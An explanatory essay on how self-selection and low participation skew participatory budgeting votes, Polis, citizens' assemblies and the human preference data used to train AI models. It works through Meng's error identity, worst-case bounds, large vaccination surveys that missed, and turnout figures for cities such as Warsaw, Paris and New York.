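# Self-selection and low participation in civic decision systems and in AI feedback

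## Three ways of asking the public, and how AI models learn from human feedback

Between elections, governments have several ways of asking residents what they want. Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Polis is a website where people vote on one another's short statements about a question. A citizens' assembly brings together a group of residents, selected partly by lot, to study a question and recommend an answer. Companies that build AI language models also ask people which of two responses is better, and use their answers to change how a model responds.

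All four methods have a target population, meaning everyone whose views the process should reflect. For a city budget, this is the city's residents. For a widely used AI model, the target population is harder to define and may include users in most countries. Usually only a small share of the target population participates, and those who do may differ from the rest in age, income, education or opinion.

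### The three civic processes

Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, after the Workers' Party won the city's 1988 election. McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, writes that it was a response to local politicians steering public money to wealthy areas while poor neighbourhoods stayed undeveloped. The first meetings took place in August 1989. Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell (2012), in *Participatory Economic Democracy in Action*, describe the yearly cycle that developed. Any citizen could attend the assemblies in the city's sixteen regions, speak, and vote on which kinds of investment the region needed most, such as sewers, paving or housing. The assemblies also elected members of a city-wide council, which drew up the investment budget within a total that City Hall set. The council gave more money to regions that had more people, lacked more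 services, or had chosen the same priorities as the city as a whole.

Attendance grew from fewer than 1,000 people in 1990 to about 40,000 in 1999, according to *What if citizens set city budgets*, from the research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI). That peak was roughly 3% of the city's population of about 1.4 million. Political support later faded, and the city's leaders suspended the process, according to WRI's case study *Porto Alegre*. A reduced version survives. In its budget proposal for 2025, the city government, the Prefeitura de Porto Alegre, set aside 20 million reais for projects that residents request through it.

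European cities mostly use a simpler process, in which residents submit project ideas, officials screen them for eligibility, residents vote on those that pass, and the city carries out the winning projects. The money usually pays for one-off projects and is a small part of the city's budget. Warsaw, for example, divides €30 million a year among a citywide pool, its 18 districts and smaller local areas.

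In Polis, which dates from 2012, an organiser posts a question and participants answer with short statements in their own words. Other participants see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. As its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explain in *Polis* (2021), software then groups people who voted alike and picks out statements supported in every group. Its most consequential use in government, as of 2021, was in Taiwan, where participants on a platform called vTaiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

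To form a citizens' assembly, organisers invite randomly chosen people and select a panel from those who volunteer, usually with quotas so that it resembles the population. The panel hears from experts, deliberates over several weeks or months, and writes recommendations, which the government is usually free to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* discusses the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly in Canada as an example of lay citizens representing other citizens. Its members, who held no elected office, were asked to assess the province's electoral system and design a new one.

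### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it on example answers that people have written. But perfect answers are slow to write, and no single correct response can easily capture qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process step by step. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In one recorded comparison, for a question about who was president of South Africa, the rater preferred GPT-4's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to another model's answer, Jacob Zuma. Developers use many such records, called preference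 data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts what raters will choose. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty if it drifts too far from its earlier behaviour.

The usual formula for the reward model's predictions is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

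Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. In this basic version, the formula does not identify the rater. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and the 27 who disagreed affect the result only by reducing the gap. It matters who the raters are, because a different hundred could produce a different gap or reverse it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares the survey's title, describes preference data as a proxy that developers need because nobody can write human preferences as a precise formula. Preference data is no longer the only training signal. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which leaves the raters' role intact. Others reduce that role by having an AI system supply the judgments or by training the model on tasks with answers that a program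 can check.

### Where people drop out

A person's view can affect the result only if they are eligible, hear about the process, are invited (if the process uses invitations), take part, stay to the end, and have their contribution counted. Multiplying the shares who pass each step gives the share of eligible people whose views count. If 40% of eligible residents hear about a vote, 20% of those cast a ballot and 90% of the ballots are valid, the result reflects the votes of 7.2% of eligible residents. The table shows who remains at each step in the typical form of each process.

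| Step | Participatory budgeting (European form) | Polis | Citizens' assembly | AI preference data from hired raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Residents who meet the city's rules on age and residence | Anyone the organiser admits | People on the register or address list | People the company or its contractor is willing to hire |
| Aware | Residents who hear of the vote | People who come across the link | Mostly people who open the letter | People who come across the job |
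| Invited | No individual invitation | Usually no individual invitation | People in the random draw | Applicants who pass the screening |
| Taking part | Residents who vote | People who vote on at least one statement | Volunteers who then win a seat | Raters who accept tasks |
| Staying to the end | Nearly all voters, since voting takes one sitting | People who keep voting on statements | Members who attend to the last session | Raters who keep working |
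| Counted | People with valid ballots | People with seven or more votes | Members present for the final decisions | Raters whose comparisons the developer keeps |

Most of the people whom participatory budgeting and Polis miss never heard of the process, or heard of it and did not bother to take part. Polis also leaves participants out of its opinion groups if they voted on fewer than seven statements, because people with so few votes would otherwise bunch together in the middle of its map of opinion. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

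Most people invited to a citizens' assembly do not volunteer, and many who volunteer do not get a seat. Because invited people decide for themselves whether to volunteer, the pool of volunteers is imbalanced. The organisers can undo some of this imbalance when they select the panel.

With hired raters, the main loss of participation comes at the start, because most people who use a model were never candidates for the job of judging its answers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most end users have relatively little influence over how developers design and build these systems.

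Each step can also change who is left. In Porto Alegre in 2002, households with incomes of up to four times the minimum wage made up 43.5% of the city. Marquetti and colleagues report that people from these households were 69.3% of those at the open regional meetings, 55.5% of the delegates elected there, and 50.0% of the budget council. The poor were over-represented at every stage, contrary to what critics of open meetings usually fear, but by less each time. Attendance figures alone would therefore have overstated their share of the council that drew up the budget.

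### Turnout, self-selection, non-response and skew

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, half are homeowners and half are renters. The town council holds an online vote, open to all of them, on whether to turn a car park into a playground. Six hundred people vote, so turnout, the share of eligible people who take part, is 6%. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, as these voters did. If 420 of the voters are homeowners, then homeowners make up 70% of the voters but only 50% of the town's adults. This difference is called a skew, and here it is 20 percentage points.

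Self-selection makes skew likely but does not guarantee it. If 300 owners and 300 renters had voted, people would still have selected themselves and turnout would still have been 6%, but there would have been no skew in home ownership. High turnout does not rule out skew either. If 6,000 people vote and 4,200 of them are owners, turnout is 60% and the skew is still 20 points.

Suppose the council instead writes to 1,000 adults, drawn at random, and asks them to join a panel. They happen to include 500 owners and 500 renters. Sixty owners and 20 renters accept, so owners are 75% of the volunteers, a skew of 25 points. The 920 who don't accept are the non-response. Non-response is also self-selection, because each person who receives an invitation decides whether to join. But the council knows whom it asked, and if its records show who owns and who rents, it can work out that 12% of owners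 accepted and only 4% of renters. After an open vote, it has no record of the people who saw the announcement and ignored it.

### Three meanings of "representative"

A group might be "representative" because it has the same demographics as the target population, because it holds the same opinions in the same proportions, or because it is entitled to speak for everyone else. People easily confuse these meanings. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's history and conclude that it is rarely enough by itself, so a speaker should add in what way a group is representative and to what extent.

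The town shows how a group can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Suppose 60% of its adults want the playground. An open vote attracts 300 owners and 300 renters, but parents of small children are keener to vote in both groups, and 80% of the ballots are in favour. The voters match the town in home ownership but not in opinion. A club whose members all own their homes might happen to split 60 to 40 in favour, matching the town's opinion while leaving out every renter. The council might match the town in neither respect, with eight of its twelve members against the playground, and still be entitled to decide because voters elected it and can remove it. A polling company could interview 1,000 adults who match the town in both respects without giving any of them the right to decide.

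Even a demographic match depends on which characteristics someone chooses to compare, because no group smaller than the population can match it on everything. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, yet they picked one with a small Black population and left Black residents' answers out of their results. Readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

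Political philosophers have argued for decades over how much it matters that representatives resemble the people they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 distinction between descriptive representation, which is this kind of resemblance, and authorization, the process by which a representative gains the standing to act for others. Pitkin thought voters should choose representatives for what they do, and objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability. Anne Phillips replied that people from excluded groups raise interests that others overlook, and that their presence can strengthen the legitimacy of democratic institutions. Iris Marion Young pointed out that a shared identity has limits, since a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. These positions are partly compatible.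 Resemblance may well add to what a group knows and increase others' trust in it, but it does not by itself authorize the group to act for them.

American farm statistics went through a change of this kind. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, who were valued for their good judgment and therefore deliberately unlike the average farmer. As Chasalow and Levy recount, problems with accuracy led the department in the 1920s to ask farmers only about their own farms, so it began to matter whether those farms resembled the rest. The department eventually adopted random sampling, which introduced non-response and ended its long relationships with the volunteers. A random sample could represent American farmers better while giving them a smaller role in the work.

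A citizens' assembly tries to assemble a panel that looks like the public, and it has a mandate because a government has asked it for advice. AI raters have a weaker claim to a mandate. Their choices define the "human preferences" that a model learns, but Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values the raters should put first. Even if a company recruited raters who matched its users exactly in age, sex and country, those users would have had no say in choosing them.

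## How low turnout and skewed turnout produce error

Suppose a town of 100,000 adults holds a vote on building a new library, and 2,000 people take part. If those 2,000 had been picked at random, their answer would be close to the town's, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. The margin would be about the same in a country of 100 million. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough for a pot of any size, as long as someone has stirred the soup.

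A turnout of 2% does little harm by itself. But if people who want the library are more likely to vote than people who don't, the result will overstate support for it. More votes in the same proportions would reduce random error but wouldn't correct this skew.

### Meng's identity

Meng, a statistician at Harvard, began this work after a government agency asked for help with a practical question: is a random survey of 5% of a population more trustworthy than administrative records that cover 80% of it? His answer rests on an equation for the error of any average:

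error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average among the people who took part minus the average among everyone. For a yes-or-no question, each supporter scores 1 and each opponent scores 0, so the average is the share of people in support.

Here f is turnout as a fraction. The second term, √((1 − f)/f), is very large when hardly anyone takes part and zero when everyone does.

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population, which measures how much people disagree. If a share p supports the proposal, σ equals √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when opinion divides evenly and 0 when everyone agrees, in which case any single vote would match the opinion of the whole population.

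The letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation, across all eligible people, between a person's opinion and whether they took part. Taking part is also scored as 1 or 0. The correlation is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if both are equally likely.

The equation follows from algebra alone. The error equals the covariance between opinion and participation, divided by turnout, f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the expression above. The equation therefore holds for any vote or survey, whatever people's reasons for taking part or staying away, provided that the recorded answers are what people really think.

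In the library vote, suppose exactly half the town wants the library. Of the 50,000 supporters, 1,140 (2.28%) vote, and of the 50,000 opponents, 860 (1.72%) vote. Turnout is 2% and the library gets 57% of the votes, an error of 7 percentage points. Since √(0.98/0.02) is 7 and σ is 0.5, the correlation between voting and supporting the library must be 0.07 / (7 × 0.5), or 0.02. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation that small as negligible, but here it turns a tie into a 14-point win. At these voting rates, the library would win whenever more than 43% of the town wanted it.

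Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data at hand. It is approximately

effective sample size = (f / (1 − f)) × (1 / ρ²)

The effective sample size for the library vote is 51. As a check, a random sample of 51 people has a typical error of 0.5/√51, or 7 points, which matches the error in the vote. The formula for effective sample size does not include the number of voters, so in a city of 10 million with the same voting rates, 200,000 people would vote and the effective sample size would still be 51. The conventional margin of error would fall to about 0.2 points, but the result would still be wrong by 7 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

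Calculating ρ requires an outside record of what the whole population thinks or did, such as an election result, because the votes being studied come only from people who took part. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 US election survey and voting for Donald Trump. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people drawn at random.

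*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 adults. Before any weighting, the effective sample size for Trump's vote share was between 12 and 22 in every state. Texas, with 4,222 respondents, had an effective sample size of 19, barely more than the 17 for Wyoming, which had only 88 respondents.

### Why lower turnout does not automatically mean a larger error

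The middle term of the identity grows as turnout falls. It is 2 at a turnout of 20%, 7 at 2% and about 10 at 1%. Low turnout would therefore multiply the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ usually changes with turnout too. In the table, half the population supports the proposal, and supporters and opponents always vote at rates in the ratio 2.28 to 1.72.

| Turnout | Supporters who vote | Opponents who vote | √((1 − f)/f) | ρ | Error |
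|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14% | 0.86% | 9.9 | 0.014 | 7 points |
| 2% | 2.28% | 1.72% | 7.0 | 0.020 | 7 points |
| 20% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 2.0 | 0.070 | 7 points |
| 80% | 91.2% | 68.8% | 0.5 | 0.280 | 7 points |

The reason is easier to see in another form of the same identity. For a yes-or-no question,

error = p(1 − p) × (supporters' voting rate − opponents' voting rate) / turnout

If both groups' turnout rates halve, overall turnout and the gap between the groups' rates both halve, so the error stays the same. Turnout affects the error only above about 88%, because by then every supporter has voted and any further votes must come from opponents.

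Meng also points out that a small gap between two groups' response rates can noticeably distort a result when few people respond. If only 1% of people respond overall, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is a tenth of the response rate, and an evenly divided electorate will appear to split 47.5 to 52.5.

Doubling the number of voters therefore does not necessarily improve anything. If the new voters split between the two sides in the same proportions as the old ones, the library still gets 57% of the vote.

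Low turnout allows much larger ratios between the two sides. At 90% turnout in an evenly divided town, supporters can make up at most 50 of every 90 voters, or about 56%, even if all of them vote. At 2%, all the voters could come from one side. Low turnout also means that fewer people can produce a given skew. Supporters outvoted opponents by 280 in the library vote, and a few schools or a residents' association might bring out that many people. At 60% turnout, the same lead would have given the library 50.2% of the vote.

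### Worst-case bounds

How wrong could a result be, if nothing is known about the people who stayed away? Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, answer this for election polls, and the same arithmetic applies to any vote. The lowest possible support in the whole population is the figure that would result if every non-voter were opposed. The highest is the figure that would result if every non-voter were in favour:

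lowest = turnout × support among voters

highest = lowest + share who did not vote

Suppose turnout is 15% and 60% of voters support a project. The lowest possible support among all residents is 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, and the highest is 9% plus 85%, or 94%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of residents who did not take part, whatever the size of the city. For 60% support among voters to guarantee a majority of all residents, turnout would have to exceed 83%.

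The bounds help work out what someone has to assume to accept the result. They are not a forecast, since 85% of a city is very unlikely to vote as a bloc. In this example, the project has majority support among all residents only if at least 48% of the non-voters favour it. That may well be plausible for a park, but it is much less so for a project that benefits one district.

Dominitz and Manski apply the method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who did not respond, the best estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

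Assumptions narrow this uncertainty quickly. If support for Trump among non-respondents was between 30% and 70%, the uncertainty falls to 19.7 points. If non-respondents were up to 10 points more favourable to Biden than respondents were, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and Trump's lead disappears. When a poll's response rate is this low, almost all its precision comes from the pollster's assumptions about non-respondents. The same is true of a budget vote with 2% turnout, although city governments rarely publish a margin of error for such votes.

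### Very large surveys that missed

In early 2021, several organisations were surveying Americans about COVID-19 vaccination while the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses given. Researchers could therefore check survey answers against a record of the whole population. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

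| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations shown to active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails from the Census Bureau | About 75,000 per two-week wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. By May the Household Pulse's effective sample size was also over 99% smaller than its nominal size. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the published chart, and they were centred on the wrong number. The small Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider intervals, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

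Both large surveys drew random samples, one from Facebook users and the other from households with a known phone number or email address. Their errors came from who was on those lists and who replied. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low in the Facebook survey, and these people were less likely to have had a vaccine. This cannot fully explain the errors, because the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still off by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, also contributed.

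The difference in recruitment probably mattered more than the difference in weighting. Ipsos wrote to randomly selected addresses and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey's final weighting largely did, the wave overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period.

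The CDC's own count was imperfect, and if it was off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook error could have been anywhere from 14 to 20 points. Some respondents may also have misreported whether they had been vaccinated, an error unrelated to who took part. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that Meng's framework does not account for such errors and cannot settle whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. In this case, however, both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

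Similar errors appeared elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 overestimated it by 14. Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized US surveys missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points.

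The teams that ran these surveys tried to reach a cross-section of the public and adjusted the results afterwards. Organizers of a typical budget vote or Polis conversation do neither. The resulting error isn't necessarily larger, because vaccination may have been unusually closely related to answering surveys. But having thousands of participants is no evidence that the error is small.

### Whether people who care more should count for more

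So far, an error has meant any difference between the voters' opinion and everyone's opinion. Some people would reject that definition. They argue that unequal turnout is acceptable, or even desirable, because those who turn out care most.

The argument is strongest when a decision affects a minority a great deal and everyone else only slightly. Suppose 40,000 people in the town would each gain €50 worth of use from the library, while the other 60,000 would each lose €10 through taxes. If everyone voted in their own interest, the library would lose by 60% to 40%, although it would bring its users €2 million in benefits and cost the others €600,000. If people with more at stake are more willing to spend an evening voting, supporters will turn out at a higher rate and the library may win. Correcting the result to match the whole town would discard information about how much people care.

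In 2020, Ashish Goel and Lodewijk Gelauff ran an online budget survey for the city of Austin, Texas. It let residents move money between city departments, cutting any department by at most 5%. Then a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. According to Stanford Engineering's *How do you give voters a greater voice in their local governments?*, responses rose from fewer than 40 a day to more than 3,300. People aged 18 to 34 submitted 72% of them, more than double their share of the population. Nearly half of respondents wanted the maximum cut to the police budget.

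Goel asked whether the team should seek a demographically balanced sample or "respect the passion" of people the issue had mobilised. Gelauff thought equitable participation did not require equal representation on everything, because it is important to know that some people care more. The team published age-adjusted results, which reduced the average cut from 2.88% to 2.24%, but Goel was not sure they should have.

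Gelauff and Goel (2023) conclude in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* that opinion in the city had really changed. Respondents to a second survey in 2021 were demographically similar to those before the murder, and they still wanted further cuts. This is reasonable evidence, but people had selected themselves both times. Two groups can match in age and race and still differ in how strongly their members feel about the police.

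The argument from strength of interest depends on turnout being a good measure of how much people care. But some people who care never hear about the vote or cannot take part. For example, two districts might each have 200 people who care enough to vote. In the first, 80% of them hear about the vote and 90% of those are free to take part, so 144 vote. In the second, 30% hear about it and half of those are free, so 30 vote. The first district has almost five times as many votes, although the same number of people care in each. If twice as many people in the second district cared, it would still have only 60 votes.

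In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, most non-voters had not heard of the budget vote. In Austin, the pandemic prevented the city from sending staff to particular neighbourhoods or holding events in libraries, churches and senior centres. White residents were over-represented among respondents, while Black and Latino residents and people over 45 were under-represented. Gelauff and Goel also found that White respondents supported police cuts more than Black respondents did, even though the protests were about racial justice. Black residents are unlikely to have responded less because they cared less about policing. More of them might well have responded if the city could have reached them in person, and their answers would probably have made the result less favourable to police cuts.

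Even when everyone has equal access, how much people speak up is an imperfect sign of how much they care. Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* describes a study of gun-control discussions on Twitter, where men and women were equally represented and users leaned Democratic. Using a model, the researchers estimated that men and Republicans still contributed disproportionately to the discussion. Greater interest is one explanation, but Soroush Vosoughi, one of the researchers, points out that people may also stick to topics they feel comfortable discussing in public.

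An online vote takes a few minutes, so casting one shows little about how much a person cares. Attending a three-hour meeting shows more, but such meetings exclude committed people who work evenings or look after children. The argument that skewed turnout is acceptable because participants care more can justify the skew that remains among people who knew about the vote and could easily have taken part. To find out how much of the skew this covers, an organiser would have to ask a random sample of non-voters why they did not vote.

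## Who votes in participatory budgeting

In eight recent budget votes in Europe and the United States, turnout ranged from under 1% of residents to about 11%. Where researchers have studied education, voters have usually been more educated than their neighbours. They have not always been richer or whiter, since in several North American cities poor and Black residents voted at least in proportion to their share of the population.

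### Turnout

The People's Money, one of New York's two participatory budgeting processes, is citywide, and any resident aged 11 or over can vote in it, whatever their immigration status. It drew 134,418 voters in May and June 2026, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.2 Winning Ideas* (2026). That was slightly more than the 131,527 reported in the commission's *Annual Report* (2025), and well above the 110,371 ballots reported for the first cycle in its *3.2 Winning Borough Ideas*.

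The other process takes place only in districts whose City Council member chooses to run one. New York City Council (2026) reported more than 128,000 voters in 22 of the city's 51 districts that April. A year earlier, New York City Council (2025) reported 93,000 in 24 districts. Some people probably voted in both processes, so the totals for the two processes cannot be added together. District totals varied widely, with 12,030 votes in District 37 and nearly 2,000 voters in District 14. If each district has about 167,000 residents, those totals equal 7% and 1% of residents.

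Paris's participatory budget drew 162,395 votes in 2025 (City of Paris, *Les lauréats 2025*, 2025), and more than 142,000 people voted in 2024 (City of Paris, *11ème édition du Budget Participatif*, 2025). A March 2025 referendum on closing 500 streets to cars drew only about 56,500 of the city's 1.391 million registered voters (Brussels Signal, *Paris bans cars in 500 extra streets after referendum*, 2025).

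Turnout in Warsaw has fallen by about two-thirds. Almost 167,000 people voted in the first edition in 2014, according to *Wygrali wszyscy*, a report in the Catholic weekly Gość Niedzielny. By June 2026 the number was 55,366, according to Super Express' *Mieszkańcy wybrali nowe inwestycje. Wiemy, na co Warszawa wyda ponad 125 milionów*. Over the same period the budget grew from about 26 million zloty to more than 125 million. The decline in voting was gradual. Pabulib, a public archive of participatory budgeting ballots, holds 86,721 ballots for the citywide vote it lists under 2019 and 61,668 for the one it lists under 2025.

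The disappearance of paper ballots explains only part of the fall in Warsaw's voter numbers. In 2014, about 42,000 people voted on paper and roughly 125,000 voted online. In 2026, 99% of voters voted online, but there were fewer than half as many online voters as in 2014. Kraków, which is less than half Warsaw's size, had 84,842 voters in 2025, and half of them voted on paper, according to Radio Kraków's *Krakowianie wybrali. Znamy wyniki budżetu obywatelskiego 2025* (2025).

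Three more counts complete the table below. The Barcelona count comes from Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025), and the Boston count comes from TACS-New England (2026), a community organisation that took part in the process. The Chicago count, from the 40th Ward's *2026 People’s Budget Results!* (2026), is that ward's highest ever. Eligibility rules differ, so the table divides every count by the approximate total population.

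| Process | Date of vote | Voters | Residents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | Autumn 2025 | 84,842 | 800,000 | 10.6% |
| Paris | 2025 | 162,395 (votes) | 2.1 million | 7.7% |
| Chicago, 40th Ward | 2026 cycle | 2,219 (votes) | 55,000 | 4.0% |
| New York, City Council process | April 2026 | Over 128,000 | 3.7 million in 22 districts | 3.5% |
| Warsaw | June 2026 | 55,366 | 1.8 million | 3.1% |
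| Barcelona | May 2025 | 48,796 | 1.7 million | 2.9% |
| New York, The People's Money | May–June 2026 | 134,418 | 8.5 million | 1.6% |
| Boston | January–February 2026 | 4,841 | 670,000 | 0.7% |

The 40th Ward's 4% is slightly above the 1% to 3% usually quoted for Chicago's wards, but a different denominator could easily explain the gap. Kraków's turnout is 12% by Radio Kraków's figures, which implies a base of about 700,000 people rather than the whole population. Paris's 162,395 votes amount to 7.7% of residents but 11.7% of registered voters.

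Cities also differ in what they count. In Barcelona, 48,796 people cast 211,812 votes because each person could support several projects. Publishing only the number of votes would make turnout look about four times as high. In Warsaw's first participatory budget, about one in nine of the almost 167,000 votes were invalid, leaving 148,814.

### Education, income and race

The clearest evidence of a skew towards educated residents comes from Warsaw. McDonough cites an official evaluation of the fifth edition, the 2018 vote, in which people with higher education cast 78% of the votes. Part of that figure reflects Warsaw's unusually large number of graduates for Poland. But no large city has a population in which four in five adults are graduates, so graduates were almost certainly overrepresented among voters.

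Officials and politicians in Warsaw told McDonough that older and younger residents were under-represented too. In 2026, people aged 40 to 44 cast 19% of all votes, according to TVN24's *Zagłosowało ponad 55 tysięcy osób, 582 projekty do realizacji*. Turnout also varied widely by district, with 63 voters per 1,000 residents in Wesoła, on the edge of the city, and 13 per 1,000 in central Śródmieście.

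Less advantaged residents vote less even though anyone can take part. One Warsaw politician thought that people with more pressing problems naturally put a budget vote far down their list. McDonough suspects that the city's approach also contributed, because officials saw the process as equally open to everyone and made little effort to reach particular groups. The figures are compatible with both explanations.

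Benzoni Baláž and Gašparík (2023), in *Who Participates in Participatory Budgeting*, studied the first five years of participatory budgeting in the Czech city of Brno, from 2017 to 2021. They collected data on the age, gender, education, economic activity and project preferences of all participants. The voters were not representative of the city's population, and so some groups had a disproportionate say. They place Brno within a wider pattern in Central and Eastern Europe, where participatory budgeting has brought small changes and done little to favour marginalised groups, which was an aim of the Brazilian original.

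North American results look different. In 2016 the nonprofit Public Agenda published a study of participatory budgeting in the United States and Canada, covering more than 70,000 participants in 2014 and 2015. Nyczepir, in *Local Participatory Budgeting Might Not Be ‘One Size Fits All’*, summarised its findings:

| Group | Compared with the local population |
|---|---|
| Low-income households | Proportional or over-represented, in general |
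| Black residents | Proportional or over-represented in most communities |
| Women | Over-represented in almost all communities |
| Hispanic residents | Under-represented in most communities |
| People aged 18 to 44 | Under-represented |
| People with less formal education | Under-represented |

Income and education usually go together, but here they suggest opposite conclusions about how well the process reached disadvantaged residents. A city that checked only its voters' incomes might conclude that it had reached these residents well.

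New York's citywide process has gone further than most in reaching groups that usually take little part in politics. In the 2025 voter survey, about 30% of respondents identified as Black, 16% as Asian and 15% as White. In the 2020 census, roughly 20% of New Yorkers were Black, 16% Asian and 31% White. The comparison is rough because these census figures count Hispanic residents, another 28%, as a separate group, while the survey asked about race and Hispanic identity in two questions. About 22% of respondents were learning English, 8% lived in public housing and 58% were women.

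Ballot counts by borough, which don't rely on a survey, suggest something similar. In 2026 the Bronx, the city's poorest borough, had 35,067 voters, or about 2.5% of its residents. Manhattan, the richest, had 18,626, or about 1.1%. These counts cannot show who voted within each borough, and better-off Bronx residents may have voted more than their neighbours. But richer areas did not dominate the vote. The commission is legally required to reach certain priority groups and pays community organisations to collect ballots, so its results show what a process can achieve with that effort, rather than what happens when a city only opens a website.

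### Surveys of voters are also self-selected

Cities get most of what they know about their voters from optional questionnaires, so people select themselves twice, first by voting and then by responding. Suppose 1,000 people vote, half of them graduates. If 80% of the graduates and 40% of the others fill in the questionnaire, the city receives 400 forms from graduates and 200 from everyone else, and will report that two-thirds of its voters are graduates. The responses could just as easily underrepresent graduates and hide a real skew towards them.

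In New York, 73% of voters answered the 2025 survey, which the commission printed on the back of the paper ballot and offered after the online ballot. Because this response rate is high, the worst-case bounds used for low-turnout votes are informative here. If 30% of respondents were Black, then at least about 22% of all voters were Black, even if nobody who skipped the survey was. So Black residents were at least close to proportionally represented.

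The result for White residents is less certain but still fairly strong. They were 15% of respondents, or 11% of all voters. Another 12% of respondents preferred not to state their race. Together with the voters who didn't respond, they make up about 35% of all voters. More than half of this group would have to be White for White residents to have voted in proportion to their share of the city.

The survey is much less informative about Hispanic voters. They made up 28.7% of respondents according to the text of the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's report, but 34.3% according to its chart. Both figures are lower than the previous cycle's 37.6%. The commission suspects that fear of deportation made immigrants reluctant to answer a government survey. If so, some or all of the drop was in who answered the survey, not in who voted. The language of the ballots is firmer evidence, since every ballot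 has one. Voters cast 24% of ballots in a language other than English, including 14% in Spanish.

The City of Somerville's *Participatory Budgeting Voter Demographics* covers an optional survey offered to voters after the Massachusetts city's first vote in 2023. The survey asked about their background and their satisfaction with the process. To protect anonymity, the city sensibly did not connect the answers to the ballots, so even if the survey shows that voters are skewed, nobody can use it to check whether the skew matters, for example whether renters and homeowners wanted different projects.

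Records that cover every participant, such as those Benzoni Baláž and Gašparík collected in Brno, avoid the problem of optional answers, but they can still mislead about who voted. Warsaw has no minimum voting age, and children under 13 can vote with a parent's consent. The Pabulib file for 2025 includes voters aged zero, presumably infants whose parents voted for them, so some votes recorded for young children were cast by adults in their thirties and forties.

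### Who proposes the projects

Proposing a project takes more effort than voting for one, and far fewer people do it. Paris received 2,079 ideas in 2025, or one for every 78 votes.

In Warsaw, the skew toward people with higher education was larger among proposals than among votes. They submitted 88% of projects in the fifth edition and cast 78% of votes. Relative to the votes they cast, people without higher education submitted about half as many projects as graduates did.

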